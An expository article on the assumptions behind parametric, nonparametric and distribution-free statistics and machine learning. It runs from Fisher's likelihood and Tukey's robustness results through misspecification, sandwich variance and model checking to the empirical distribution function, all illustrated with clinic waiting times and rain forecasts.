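# Parametric and distribution-free statistics: what machine learning assumes about its data

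## What does it mean to assume a distribution for data?

Parametric statistics, which R. A. Fisher did much to establish in the 1920s, assumes that the data came from a probability distribution of known form, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution, and uses the data to estimate the few numbers that the form leaves unspecified. Nonparametric statistics does not assume a known form. Neither does most of machine learning, which builds programs that predict from examples, and some of its methods assume no distribution for the data at all. A method that assumes less can be used on a wider range of data, but its guarantees are weaker.

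Two small problems show the differences. A walk-in clinic records how many minutes each patient waits and wants to tell the next patient what to expect, so the outcome is a number. A weather office forecasts every evening whether it will rain the next day, or how likely rain is, and the outcome is yes or no.

### Measures and models

"Distribution" is the everyday word for a probability measure, a rule that gives every event a number from 0 to 1. The whole range of possibilities gets 1, and when events cannot happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. *Declarative Statistics* (2017) gives the usual formal version, after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, which has three parts: a set of outcomes, a collection of events (each a set of outcomes), and the measure itself. If tomorrow's weather can only be rainy or dry, one number is enough to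 specify the measure, because a 0.3 probability of rain means a 0.7 probability of dry weather. A wait can take any value above zero, so its measure is usually described by a curve called the density. The area under the curve between 10 and 20 minutes is the probability that the wait lasts between 10 and 20 minutes.

To assume a distribution for data is to suppose that one such measure, the data-generating distribution, stands behind them, and that the data are draws from it. Nobody observes it. The clinic has a few hundred waits and must reason backwards, and for that it needs a set of candidates. This set is the statistical model. The University of Bath's *Statistical models*, a chapter of lecture notes, describes how such a set comes about: start with every possible distribution over the outcomes and rule most of them out. The notes are frank that people make models and that no arbiter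 exists to name the true one. (Usage varies. Some writers on machine learning call a single distribution a statistical model.)

A parametric model is a set of distributions in which a finite list of unknown numbers identifies each member. One example, from Cox's *Principles of Statistical Inference* (2006), is the exponential model. It gives a wait of y minutes at the clinic the density ρe^(−ρy), where the rate ρ is the only unknown and 1/ρ is the mean wait. Estimating the mean therefore determines the whole distribution. If the mean is 20 minutes, the share of patients who wait more than an hour is e^(−3), or about 5%, and the clinic can calculate this even if nobody in its records has waited that long. But the figure is reliable only if the exponential form fits the waits. Suppose the clinic runs a quick line for prescriptions and a slow one for everything else, so that waits cluster around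 5 minutes and around 50. No value of ρ gives a density with two peaks, so the model is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the distribution that generated the data.

A nonparametric model is a set of distributions too large for any finite list of numbers to describe. It may still exclude many distributions. For example, one nonparametric model contains only the distributions of waits that have a smooth density, and another contains only distributions with a finite variance. The lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016) describe the largest such model, which contains every distribution, so the only remaining assumption is that the data are an independent sample from one of them.

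The distinction doesn't matter for a single day of rain or no rain, because one number, the probability of rain, describes every possible distribution. But thirty days can turn out in 2^30 ways, a little over a billion, and an unrestricted distribution needs a separate probability for all but one of them. A month of weather data is too little to estimate that many probabilities. The assumptions that matter here are about how the days relate to one another.

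### Independence and order

The usual assumption is that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each data point is a separate draw from the same distribution. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls it the standard assumption in machine learning. For the rain days, it means that every day has the same chance p of rain, whatever the weather was before. A particular sequence of 30 days with k wet ones then has probability p^k(1 − p)^(30−k), so there is one unknown instead of a billion. This describes weather poorly, since wet days come in runs.

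Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. For a 30-day month, the probability of a particular sequence of wet and dry days can depend on the number of wet days, but not on which days they are. There are 31 possible counts, from 0 to 30, and their probabilities sum to 1, so 30 free numbers specify the distribution. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable because independence makes the joint probability a product, and reordering the factors doesn't change the product (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*).

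Exchangeable draws need not be independent. *Convex geometry of finite exchangeable laws and de Finetti style representation* (2021) uses the example of an urn with two red balls and one green. We draw all three, one at a time, without replacement. The green ball is equally likely to come first, second or third, so the three possible color orders have probability 1/3 each and the draws are exchangeable. Each draw, taken alone, is red with probability 2/3. But the draws are not independent, because after a green ball the next is certainly red, while after a red ball the next is red with probability 1/2.

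The draws also don't behave like independent draws from an urn whose contents someone chose at random beforehand. If each draw had some chance g of being green, two greens in a row would have probability g². Two greens never occur in the real urn, so g would have to be zero every time, and no green ball could ever appear.

Exchangeable data can also depend on each other in the opposite direction. This example adapts one about coins from Shafer and Vovk. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a month is wet, with a 0.9 chance of rain each day, or dry, with a 0.1 chance, and that the days within the month are independent. Someone who doesn't know which kind of month it is gives the first day a 50% chance of rain. The probability that the first two days are both wet is 0.41, so after a wet first day the chance of rain on the second rises to 82%. The order of the days still carries no information,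 so rain three weeks ago is as good a clue as rain yesterday. Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable sequence that can be extended indefinitely is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, as this one is. The theorem doesn't apply to the urn because the urn runs out of balls.

### Predictors, loss and risk

Machine learning usually aims at a good prediction, and an estimate of the distribution is at most a means to it. A predictor, in the terms of Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, is a function that turns an input into a prediction. The clinic might feed in the hour of arrival and the number of people already waiting, and get back "25 minutes". A loss function scores one prediction against one outcome. With squared error, a patient who was told 25 minutes and waited 35 costs 100. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss under the data-generating distribution:

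R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)],

where f is the predictor, X the input and Y the outcome.

If we know the distribution, we can calculate which predictor has the lowest risk. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 1 and getting wet without one has a loss of 4. If the probability of rain is p, predicting "dry" has an expected loss of 4p and predicting "rain" has an expected loss of 1 − p. These are equal when p is 20%, and "rain" is the better prediction when p is higher.

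Hardt and Recht begin, before introducing probability, with a population of sea snails whose sex must be guessed from the number of rings on the shell. Anyone who could count the whole population would choose the more common sex for each number of rings. Since nobody can count them all, a distribution replaces the population as a rough model of it. Risk is then a property of the distribution. A forecaster who assumes no distribution can still add up losses over past days, but cannot define expected loss without specifying a probability measure.

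### From strong assumptions to weak ones

The common assumptions fall into a rough order, which the table gives from the strongest to the weakest.

| Assumption | In the two examples | What the step gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A parametric family | Waits follow an exponential distribution with unknown rate. | Nothing yet: a few estimated numbers settle every probability. |
| Smoothness or bounded moments | The density of waits has no jumps, or their variance stays below a known limit. | The shape is open, so the mean no longer determines how many people wait an hour. |
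| i.i.d. draws from any distribution | Each wait is a separate draw from one distribution of any shape. | Nothing limits rare, enormous values, so no fixed amount of data guarantees a good estimate of the mean. |
| Exchangeability | Every ordering of the waits is equally probable. | Independence goes, so one outcome may carry information about another. |
| A fixed population with randomly drawn data | Last year's waits are a fixed list, and a clerk draws 100 of them by lot. | The outcomes have no distribution, and conclusions reach no further than the list. |
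| An arbitrary sequence | Rain comes or stays away in any pattern whatever. | No probability statement about the outcomes survives, only a comparison of one forecaster's losses with another's. |

The first four lines are nested, at least when smoothness or bounded moments are assumed together with i.i.d. draws, as they usually are. The fixed population fits less neatly. The 100 sampled waits are exchangeable because drawing lots without replacement works like drawing from the urn. The clerk therefore creates exchangeability by drawing lots, whereas in the clinic's ordinary records it is an assumption about patients and staff.

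Statisticians call inference design-based when they treat the population as a fixed list, and superpopulation inference when they imagine an infinite population behind the data. Both ideas are about a century old. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces finite populations to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Arthur Bowley in 1926, and infinite ones to Fisher and to "Student", who remarked in 1908 that the "indefinitely large population need not actually exist". The choice affects what a margin of error refers to. For example, a clinic that recorded every wait last year has nothing left to sample. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) argues that if the clinic still reports a standard error for the average, it is describing an imaginary process that could have produced other patients, rather than the patients it saw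 last year.

Design-based guarantees are more demanding in one respect. They must hold for each fixed population whose values meet certain regularity conditions, not merely on average over populations that might have arisen, as *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) stresses. They also reduce precision in experiments. If the clinic assigns patients at random to two booking systems, it never sees how long each patient would have waited under the other system. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) explains that an investigator who assumes a superpopulation can estimate the variance of the measured effect more and more accurately as data accumulate. With a fixed population this is often impossible, and the investigator has to settle for an estimate that tends to be too large.

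### Three places for probability

Probability can enter a prediction problem as a description of the data, as in the exponential model of waits. It can also enter as randomness that the investigator or the algorithm introduces, such as the clerk's lots, the random assignment to a booking system, or the random split of a dataset into one half for fitting a predictor and another for testing it. It can also be a predictor's output, as when the weather office announces a 70% chance of rain.

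Any of these can occur without the others. The clerk's sample involves chance, although the waits on the list are fixed numbers. A program that announces "25 minutes" doesn't output a probability, even if its designers proved its accuracy for i.i.d. data. The weather office can print 70% every evening without believing that chance produces the weather. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, note that machine learning uses probabilities both as predictions and as the true distributions behind the data, and they object to the second use in social settings. Someone who accepts their objection can still issue probabilities as forecasts.

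The separation also helps in reading a guarantee such as "correct with probability 95%", which may refer to the datasets an assumed distribution could have generated or to the samples the clerk could have drawn. In the second case alone, the investigator knows the probabilities from having arranged them.

### "Nonparametric", "distribution-free" and "assumption-free"

Writers often use "nonparametric" and "distribution-free" as if they meant the same thing. Bradley (1960), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Tests*, called the terms "neither semantically satisfactory nor synonymous" but used them interchangeably, following common usage. Bradley defined a nonparametric test as one that makes no hypothesis about the value of a parameter, and a distribution-free test as one that makes no assumption about the precise form of the population. Bradley added that distribution-free tests still commonly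 assume that the population is continuous, and sometimes that it is symmetrical.

In current usage, "nonparametric" describes the size of the model, and "distribution-free" describes a guarantee that holds whichever distribution produced the data. If 99 patients' recorded waits and the next patient's wait are exchangeable, and no two are equal, each of the hundred is equally likely to be the longest. The next patient therefore has a 1% chance of waiting longer than everyone before, whatever the shape of the distribution. A parametric method that assumes waits are normal puts the 1% mark at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which is right if the assumption holds and can be badly wrong if it doesn't. The distribution-free result uses only the ranks of the waits, whose probabilities are fixed by exchangeability. Conformal prediction, a method that puts error bounds around the output of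 any predictor, uses the same fact. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) distinguishes it from nonparametric statistics because nonparametric results commonly need smoothness, a much stronger condition than exchangeability. But smoothness often makes it possible to estimate the average wait for each kind of patient.

Methods described by either word still make assumptions. Cox observed that nonparametric models "usually contain strong assumptions about independencies". The waits at the clinic may not be independent, since one emergency at ten in the morning lengthens every wait until noon. Replacing the exponential curve with a curve of any shape doesn't remove that dependence.

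"Assumption-free" is the loosest of the three terms. Wasserman (2015), in *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics*, gives an "assumption-free" account of the lasso, a technique for fitting linear predictors that rely on few inputs. The theorem requires the data to be draws from some distribution, and the proof takes the variables to be bounded, but the true relationship need not be linear, nor the noise normal. The same notes later discuss predicting an individual sequence, where the data need not be random. Even there, the forecaster has to know the possible outcomes, such as rain or no rain, and fix a set of rival forecasters for comparison.

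## What does Fisher's parametric method assume, and what does it gain?

Most of the parametric method's vocabulary comes from Fisher (1922), *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*. Fisher thought statisticians had confused themselves by using one word, such as "mean", for both the true value they wanted to know and the value they calculated from data. He called the true value a parameter and the calculated value a statistic. The clinic's long-run mean wait is a parameter, and the average of the waits in its records is a statistic. Stigler (2005), in *Fisher in 1921*, credits Fisher's paper with the modern sense of "parameter" and regards the restriction to parametric families as a "crucial limitation". The restriction allowed Fisher to define the other concepts and ask questions that nobody could have asked before.

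### Reducing data to a few numbers

Fisher thought the purpose of statistics was to reduce data. Nobody can take in thousands of figures at once, so the statistician replaces them with a few that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. To define "relevant", Fisher imagined a "hypothetical infinite population" from which the data are a random sample, and described that population with a few parameters. Information is relevant if it helps to estimate those parameters, and the statistician can discard the rest.

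A probability is then a proportion within the imagined population. Saying that a five has a probability of one-sixth means that exactly one-sixth of an infinite number of throws, with the die in its original condition, would be fives. This can be true even if six throws, or six million, give a different proportion, and even if the real die eventually wears out.

Fisher divided the work into three problems. Specification is the choice of a mathematical form for the population, such as an exponential distribution for waiting times. Estimation is the choice of statistics to calculate from the sample. Distribution is the problem of working out how those statistics vary from one sample to another, which gives the margin of error.

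The paper has much to say about estimation and distribution and little about specification, which Fisher left to "the practical statistician". Experience may suggest which forms suit a kind of data, a larger sample can support a more elaborate form, and the choice is limited to forms that statisticians know how to handle. Fisher expected that last limit to move within a generation. The method was therefore never tied to the normal distribution, although it does need some family. (Fisher later devised a test for experiments that relies on random assignment and needs no family.)

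### Likelihood

Suppose 12 of the last 30 days were wet, and the weather office assumes that every day independently has the same chance p of rain. The probability of the sequence it recorded is p^12(1 − p)^18. With p fixed, this formula gives a probability for each possible sequence of days. Fisher instead held the data fixed and let p vary, and called the result the likelihood of p. The recorded sequence is about 23 times as probable with p = 0.4 as with p = 0.2, so the likelihood of 0.4 is about 23 times as great.

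The method of maximum likelihood chooses the parameter value with the greatest likelihood. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which has its peak in the same place:

log L(p) = 12 log p + 18 log(1 − p).

The slope, 12/p − 18/(1 − p), is zero at p = 12/30, so the estimate is 40%, the observed share of wet days.

Likelihood is not probability, so the comparison above doesn't make p = 0.4 "23 times as probable" as p = 0.2. That claim would require a probability for each value of p before anyone saw the data. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Bayes treated all values of p as equally probable, and statisticians called this kind of reasoning inverse probability. Fisher objected that it gives different answers on different scales. Someone who knew just as little could measure the chance of rain by an angle θ, with sin θ = 2p − 1, and treat all angles as equally probable. The probability that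 p is below 0.1 would then be about 20%, compared with 10% on Bayes's scale. The maximum likelihood estimate is the same on both scales. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, a commentary on the 1922 paper, describes how Bayesians later revived inverse probability by treating probability as a degree of belief.

The shape of the log-likelihood also gives a margin of error. If it has a sharp peak, values slightly away from the estimate fit the data much worse, so the data determine the parameter closely. In large samples the variance of the estimate is approximately

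−1 / (second derivative of log L at its peak).

For the rain data, this variance is p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of days. Its square root, the standard error, is about 9 percentage points. This figure depends on the days being independent. If a wet day makes rain on the next day 40 points more likely than a dry day does, the true standard error is about 13 points.

### The normal model

The normal distribution has two parameters, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. For n independent observations y₁, …, yₙ,

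log L(μ, σ) = −n log σ − (n/2) log 2π − Σ(yᵢ − μ)² / (2σ²).

The slope in μ is Σ(yᵢ − μ)/σ². It is zero when μ equals the sample average ȳ. The slope in σ is −n/σ + Σ(yᵢ − μ)²/σ³. Setting this to zero, with ȳ in place of μ, gives

σ̂² = (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

Three waits of 10, 20 and 30 minutes therefore give a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 8.2. Many statisticians would divide by n − 1 instead of n, which makes the estimated variance right on average over many samples and here gives a standard deviation of 10. Stigler traces Fisher's first paper to this question. Fisher wrote it as a student in 1912 and argued for dividing by n. With 400 waits, the two standard deviations differ by about an eighth of one percent.

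The sum of squares in the same formula, Σ(yᵢ − μ)², equals nσ̂² + n(ȳ − μ)², so the likelihood depends on the data only through ȳ and σ̂. Two clinics with the same number of patients, the same average and the same standard deviation would have the same likelihood for every μ and σ, even if one had several very long waits and the other had none. Fisher called a statistic sufficient if, once we know it, no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the parameter. In the normal model ȳ and σ̂ are jointly sufficient, so once we know them, the very long waits add no information about μ and σ, although they may be good evidence against the model.

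### What the assumption gains

Many estimates of the same parameter are reasonable. Fisher called an estimate consistent if it would equal the parameter when calculated from the whole population. Two estimates of a normal standard deviation meet this requirement:

σ₁ = √(π/2) × (1/n) Σ|yᵢ − ȳ|

σ₂ = √[(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The first estimate multiplies the average distance from the mean by about 1.25, the correct constant for normal data. It was popular with people who did calculations by hand, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington had recommended it. The second is the maximum likelihood estimate.

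Fisher chose between σ₁ and σ₂ by comparing their errors. In large normal samples, σ₁ has variance (π/2 − 1)σ²/n, or about 0.571σ²/n, and σ₂ has variance 0.5σ²/n. The ratio is π − 2, or about 1.14, so σ₂ has what Fisher called 14% greater weight. Estimating with σ₁ takes 1,140 observations to be as accurate as σ₂ with 1,000. Fisher remarked that collecting 14% more observations is seldom less work than using the better formula.

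Efficiency expresses the same comparison as a percentage. It is the variance of the best possible estimate divided by the variance of the estimate being judged, so σ₁ is 88% efficient. An estimate with twice the standard error of the best one is 25% efficient, because it takes four times as much data to reach the same precision.

The gain is sometimes much larger. Fisher took digits from a printed table of logarithms, where every value from 0 to 1,000 should turn up equally often, and divided them into 25 samples of 100. He used each sample to estimate the middle of the range, 500. The sample mean has a standard error of 28.9. Averaging only the highest and lowest values in each sample gave a typical error of 6.9. Fisher put the efficiency of the mean at about 6%.

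For some distributions, the mean doesn't even improve with more data. Suppose someone draws lines in random directions through a point one meter from a long wall and marks where they hit it. The marks follow what is now called a Cauchy distribution, in which values far from the center are common. Fisher showed that the average of 100 marks is no more accurate than a single mark as an estimate of the center, while the median, the middle value, becomes more accurate as the sample grows. He also found that the mean is the best estimate of location for only one of the many curves the statistician Karl Pearson had cataloged, the normal curve.

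The clinic can gain in the same way. Suppose it has recorded 400 waits from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, and it wants to estimate the 95th percentile, the wait that only one patient in twenty exceeds. If it knows the distribution is exponential, it can multiply the average wait by 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20), with a standard error of 1.5 minutes. If it knows nothing about the distribution, it can sort the waits and take the 380th, with a standard error of about 2.2 minutes. This second method would need more than twice as many patients to match the precision of the first. The exponential assumption helps because it lets all 400 patients, including those who waited only three minutes, contribute to the estimate of the long waits.

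Fisher hoped that maximum likelihood would always lead to a sufficient statistic. Hand points out that the abstract of Fisher's talk to the Royal Society in November 1921 stated this as a fact, but in the paper printed five months later, Fisher wrote only that he believed it and was not satisfied with the proof. Maximum likelihood does not do so for the Cauchy distribution, where no summary shorter than the full list of values is sufficient. But later statisticians proved that for well-behaved families the maximum likelihood estimate is efficient in large samples, provided the family contains the data-generating distribution.

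### Two observations in a thousand

That condition matters even when the family is almost right. In 1960, the statistician John Tukey returned to Fisher's two estimates of spread. He supposed that most observations come from a normal distribution, but that a small fraction ε, such as readings from a careless observer or a faulty instrument, come from another normal distribution with the same center and three times the standard deviation. He asked how large ε must be before σ₁, the estimate Fisher had rejected, becomes the better one.

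*On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014) reports that most statisticians at the time were surprised that less than 1% was enough. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) gives the corrected figure as 0.0018, or fewer than two observations in a thousand.

The reason is that σ₂ squares each deviation, so its own variance depends on fourth powers. An observation from the wider distribution contributes on average 81 times as much to the fourth powers as an ordinary one, but only three times as much to the absolute deviations. Since the two formulas no longer estimate exactly the same number, the fair comparison is between variances relative to the square of whatever each one estimates. These are, multiplied by n:

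| Fraction from the wider distribution | Mean deviation (σ₁) | Standard deviation (σ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| 0.0018 | 0.582 | 0.584 |

The contamination makes σ₁ about 2% more variable and σ₂ about 17% more variable, so the 14% advantage disappears.

The contamination would also be hard to notice. In a thousand purely normal observations, on average about 2.7 lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and Tukey's contamination raises that to about 3.3. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, quotes Tukey's reasoning that analysts will detect gross departures from normality, so the practical concern is with the "indetectable or barely detectable" ones. Huber considers this insight Tukey's most decisive contribution to the subject. Eddington had already noticed that the mean deviation sometimes did better in practice, but Tukey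 identified the cause.

Real data are often much worse than Tukey's example. Hampel collected reports of gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points and copying mistakes, and concluded that 5–10% wrong values in a dataset "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". A spot check on medical data in one clinic found 8–12%. Even large, careful samples from astronomy and surveying, which should be the best examples of normal errors, have somewhat more values far from the center than a normal distribution would produce. If the errors follow the longer-tailed curves that the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys fitted to such data, the standard deviation is only 40–83% efficient, compared with 100% under the normal model.

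In his 1922 paper, Fisher advised against discarding observations merely for being extreme. He recommended treating them as a sign that the errors are not normal, and then specifying a better family of distributions. This advice is sensible for a Cauchy pattern, which is easy to recognize, but it can't help when the departure from normality is too small to notice.

Tukey's result led to robust statistics, which keeps the parametric model as an approximation and looks for estimates that remain good when the data depart from it slightly. The trimmed mean, for example, drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Hampel puts the ordinary mean's efficiency at about 70% when a tenth of the observations come from Tukey's wider distribution. A mean with 6% trimmed from each end stays above roughly 95% for any contamination from zero to a tenth. Robust estimates therefore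 give up a few percent of efficiency under the exact model to protect against a larger loss when the data depart from it. According to Huber, Tukey later advised using classical and robust methods side by side and thinking hard when they disagree.

A trimmed mean estimates the center of the bulk of the data. If the clinic needs its true average wait, for instance to plan staff hours, trimming would be a mistake because the very long waits count toward that average. Hampel gives incomes as a similar case, and recommends handling the extreme values with great care and otherwise choosing to "hope and pray".

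### Fitting the wrong family

Contamination is a slight misspecification. When the family is plainly wrong, maximum likelihood still produces an estimate, and it is possible to say what that estimate approaches as data accumulate. The answer uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If g is the density that generates the data and f is the density in the model, the divergence is

D(g‖f) = E[log g(Y) − log f(Y)],

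where the expectation is over outcomes Y drawn from g. It is the average amount by which the log density of the true distribution exceeds that of the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The log-likelihood divided by n is the average of log f(yᵢ) over the data, and for i.i.d. data this average approaches E[log f(Y)] as n grows. E[log f(Y)] equals E[log g(Y)] minus the divergence, and E[log g(Y)] is the same for every member of the family. In the long run, the member with the highest likelihood is therefore the one with the smallest divergence from g. If the family contains g, that member is g itself. Otherwise, it is the closest approximation to g in the family, as measured by the divergence.

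Suppose the clinic's waits are exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, and an analyst fits a normal distribution. The normal distribution with the smallest divergence has the same mean and variance as the waits. An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so with enough data the fitted normal has a mean and standard deviation of 10 minutes.

| | True (exponential) | Fitted normal |
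|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Median wait | 6.9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Probability of a negative wait | 0 | 16% |
| 95th percentile | 30.0 minutes | 26.4 minutes |
| Probability of waiting over 40 minutes | 1.8% | 0.13% |

The fitted model's mean is exactly right, so the clinic could use the model to plan total staff hours, but it would be a poor basis for a promise to patients. If the clinic announced that 95% of patients wait less than 26.4 minutes, about 7% would wait longer. For waits above 40 minutes, the model's probability is too low by a factor of about 14. More data would not correct these errors, because no normal distribution has a smaller divergence from the true distribution.

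The divergence D(g‖f) averages over waits that actually occur, so it is larger when the model gives low density to waits that patients experience. Placing probability on negative waits increases the divergence only because that probability is then missing from waits that can occur. The order of the two distributions also matters: D(g‖f) is about 0.42 here, but D(f‖g) is infinite because the normal allows negative waits and the exponential does not.

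The margin of error needs correcting as well. Fisher's variance formula assumes that the family contains the data-generating distribution. Peter Huber in 1967, and the econometrician Halbert White in 1982, worked out what replaces it when the family does not. For a single parameter θ, define two quantities for one observation, both calculated at the value of θ that the estimate approaches:

A = −E[second derivative of log f(Y; θ) in θ]

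B = E[(first derivative of log f(Y; θ) in θ)²].

A is the average curvature of the log-likelihood, and B is the variance of its slope across observations. When the model is right, A equals B and the variance of the estimate is 1/(nA), which is Fisher's formula. In general, the variance of the estimate is B/(nA²). With several parameters, A and B are matrices and the variance is A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because B is between two copies of A⁻¹.

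For the standard deviation of a fitted normal, A is 2/σ². If the data are normal, B is also 2/σ², but for exponential data it is 8/σ², because long waits make the slope vary much more. In the example, with 400 waits, Fisher's formula gives the estimated standard deviation a standard error of 0.35 minutes. The sandwich formula gives 0.71, which is correct for large samples. Both formulas give the mean a standard error of 0.5 minutes.

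The sandwich variance corrects the margin of error around the estimate, but the estimate still approaches the wrong value. With 10,000 waits, the normal-based estimate of the 95th percentile is 26.4 minutes, with a sandwich margin of error of 0.6 minutes. That interval is accurate for the closest normal distribution, but the true percentile is 30 minutes, far outside the interval. The basic formula also assumes that the waits are independent. An emergency that delays every patient until noon would make both standard errors too small, and correcting that requires a version of B that allows for related observations.

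### Testing the model

Fisher defended parametric families mainly on the ground that statisticians can test them. The choice of a family may be guesswork, but Fisher wrote that it is "cleared of its dangers" by a rigorous test of how well the proposed population represents the facts. Pearson had supplied such a test in 1900. The statistician divides the range of outcomes into intervals, compares the number of observations in each with the number that the model predicts, and adds up (observed − predicted)²/predicted over the intervals. The statistician then calculates how often a random sample from the proposed population would fit worse than the observed data.

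The normal model of waits fails this test. It predicts about 16 negative waits among 100, and there are none, so that interval alone adds 16 to the total. If the model were right, a total above 11 from six intervals would occur in at most about one sample in twenty.

Fisher also defended the idea of sampling from a population. He claimed that there is "no falsehood" in treating independent measurements as a random sample from an infinite population, because we can imagine that population as everything that the conditions behind the measurements would produce. The useful question is then "Of what population is this a random sample?"

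The argument assumes that the measurements are independent, which is often doubtful, as with the clinic's mornings and the weather's wet spells. It also leaves the shape of the population open, so it supports i.i.d. sampling from some distribution but gives no reason to choose an exponential or a normal one. Three years later, in *Theory of statistical estimation*, Fisher (1925) conceded that the infinite population needed "a more precise logical specification", but insisted on its practical value. Whether such a population exists is a separate dispute.

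The economist Aris Spanos has turned Fisher's remarks about testing into a full procedure. Spanos (2021), in *Statistical modeling and inference in the era of Data Science*, calls a model statistically adequate if all its probabilistic assumptions hold for the data. The analyst specifies a model, estimates it, tests every assumption, and revises the model until it passes, before using it to answer the question of interest. Spanos warns that if the model is wrong, a test with a nominal 5% chance of a false alarm can have an actual chance closer to 90%.

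Spanos demonstrates the procedure on a textbook finance example that relates Intel's monthly returns to the stock market's, using 64 observations from 2000 to 2005. A straight line seems to fit well. Its slope is 2.0 with a standard error of 0.24, and it accounts for 54% of the variation. The standard error relies on five assumptions: normal errors, a linear relationship, constant variance, independence, and parameters that do not change over time.

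To test the model's assumptions, Spanos checks whether anything can predict the residuals, the differences between the actual returns and the fitted line. If the model is adequate, nothing should predict them. A curved term for the market return has no clear effect, so the test gives no reason to reject linearity. But each residual is related to the one before, and the residuals also follow a trend over time, so independence and constant parameters both fail. Spanos concludes that the fitted line supports no reliable inferences, however good the fit. Tests of normality come last because they usually presuppose the other four assumptions.

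The example supports Spanos's reply to those who want to avoid parametric families. A 2006 textbook by Wasserman describes the aim of nonparametric inference as making "as few assumptions as possible". Spanos calls this "highly misleading" for much the same reason as Cox: nonparametric models usually still assume that the data are independent and identically distributed, and those are the assumptions that failed in the Intel data. Spanos also quotes Vladimir Vapnik, a pioneer of statistical learning theory, who complained that Fisher's approach requires the statistician to know "almost everything" in advance. Spanos's answer is to check the assumptions and revise them.

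But a test may be unable to detect that an assumption is false. Wasserman calls an assumption fragile if it holds for one distribution but fails for another that no test could reliably distinguish from the first with the available data. A result in the notes, due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, makes this exact. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is below about δ²/(4n), where δ is a small number, then any test that gives false alarms with probability α detects the difference with probability at most α + δ/2. For δ = 0.1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of detection is at most 10%, compared with 5% for a test that raises the alarm at random.

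Wasserman lists linearity and constant variance among the fragile assumptions. A relationship can bend too slightly for any test to detect, so the assumption of linearity can pass every test and still be false. Such a small bend barely changes a prediction of the average wait, but a theorem whose proof needs exact linearity may no longer apply. Spanos's procedure works well against faults as large as those in the Intel data, but it offers much less protection against Tukey's contamination.

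### Using a model without believing it

Another defense is to rely less on the model. Wasserman divides the work into three stages, which are constructing a method, interpreting its output, and studying its properties. In strong modeling, the analyst assumes at all three stages that the model is true. In weak modeling, the analyst uses the model only to construct the method and doesn't assume it is true in the other two stages.

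Least squares, which fits a line by minimizing the sum of squared errors, shows the difference. It is the maximum likelihood method for a linear relationship with normal errors of constant variance. Suppose the clinic uses it to predict waits from the number of people in the queue, and the slope is 4 minutes per person. Under strong modeling, each additional person raises the expected wait by 4 minutes. Under weak modeling, 4 minutes estimates the slope of the best straight-line approximation to the true relationship, whatever its shape. Wasserman calls such quantities projection parameters. If the wait rises slowly at first and steeply once the queue reaches ten people, the best line still exists, but its slope may not match the wait added by one more person at any queue length.

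Wasserman's notes also show how to measure the quality of a fitted model without assuming the model is true. The analyst randomly splits the data in half, chooses the inputs with one half, and estimates the coefficients and the typical size of the prediction errors with the other. In an example with wine data, this procedure selected five inputs, including alcohol and acidity. The 95% confidence interval for the prediction error was 0.65 to 0.70 without any inputs and 0.46 to 0.53 with the selected five. These intervals assume that the wines are independent draws from one distribution, but not that the relationship is linear or the errors are normal. They are also approximations that rely on a large sample. An analyst who wants an exact guarantee can estimate the median error instead of the mean, because an interval for the median uses only the ranks of the errors.

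Weak modeling loses some of the advantage of Fisher's method. The clinic's parametric estimate of the 95th percentile needed fewer than half as many patients as the estimate from sorted waits, but only because the clinic treated the exponential form as true when it interpreted the result. If the clinic uses the exponential curve only to produce a number, it has to check that number against the recorded long waits, which are as scarce as before.

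## How can a method learn without a parametric family?

Weak modeling still begins with a parametric family, but the approach Vapnik helped to found begins with the data-generating distribution itself. His lecture slides, *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, describe the core problem of statistics as finding the probability measure that produced a list of observations. Kolmogorov stated this problem in general form in the 1930s, and Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli solved part of it. In Vapnik's account, Fisher simplified the problem by choosing a family of densities in advance, which left only a few parameters to estimate.

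In this sense, a measure-based approach tries to learn the measure without assuming a formula for it. "Simplified" describes the logic, not the order of events, since Fisher's paper appeared in 1922 and the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem in 1933. In *A Useful Biased Estimator*, a review of one of Vapnik's books, Shalizi finds Vapnik's history of the field idiosyncratic.

### The empirical distribution function

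Let F(x) be the probability that a patient at the clinic waits at most x minutes. F is called the distribution function, and it determines the whole measure. The obvious estimate of F(x) is the empirical distribution function Fₙ(x), the share of the n recorded waits that lasted at most x minutes. Its graph is a staircase that rises by 1/n at each recorded wait.

By the law of large numbers, Fₙ(x) gets close to F(x) at any single x as the records accumulate. Glivenko and Cantelli proved the stronger result that, if the waits are i.i.d., the largest gap between the two curves over all x shrinks to zero with probability 1, whatever F is.

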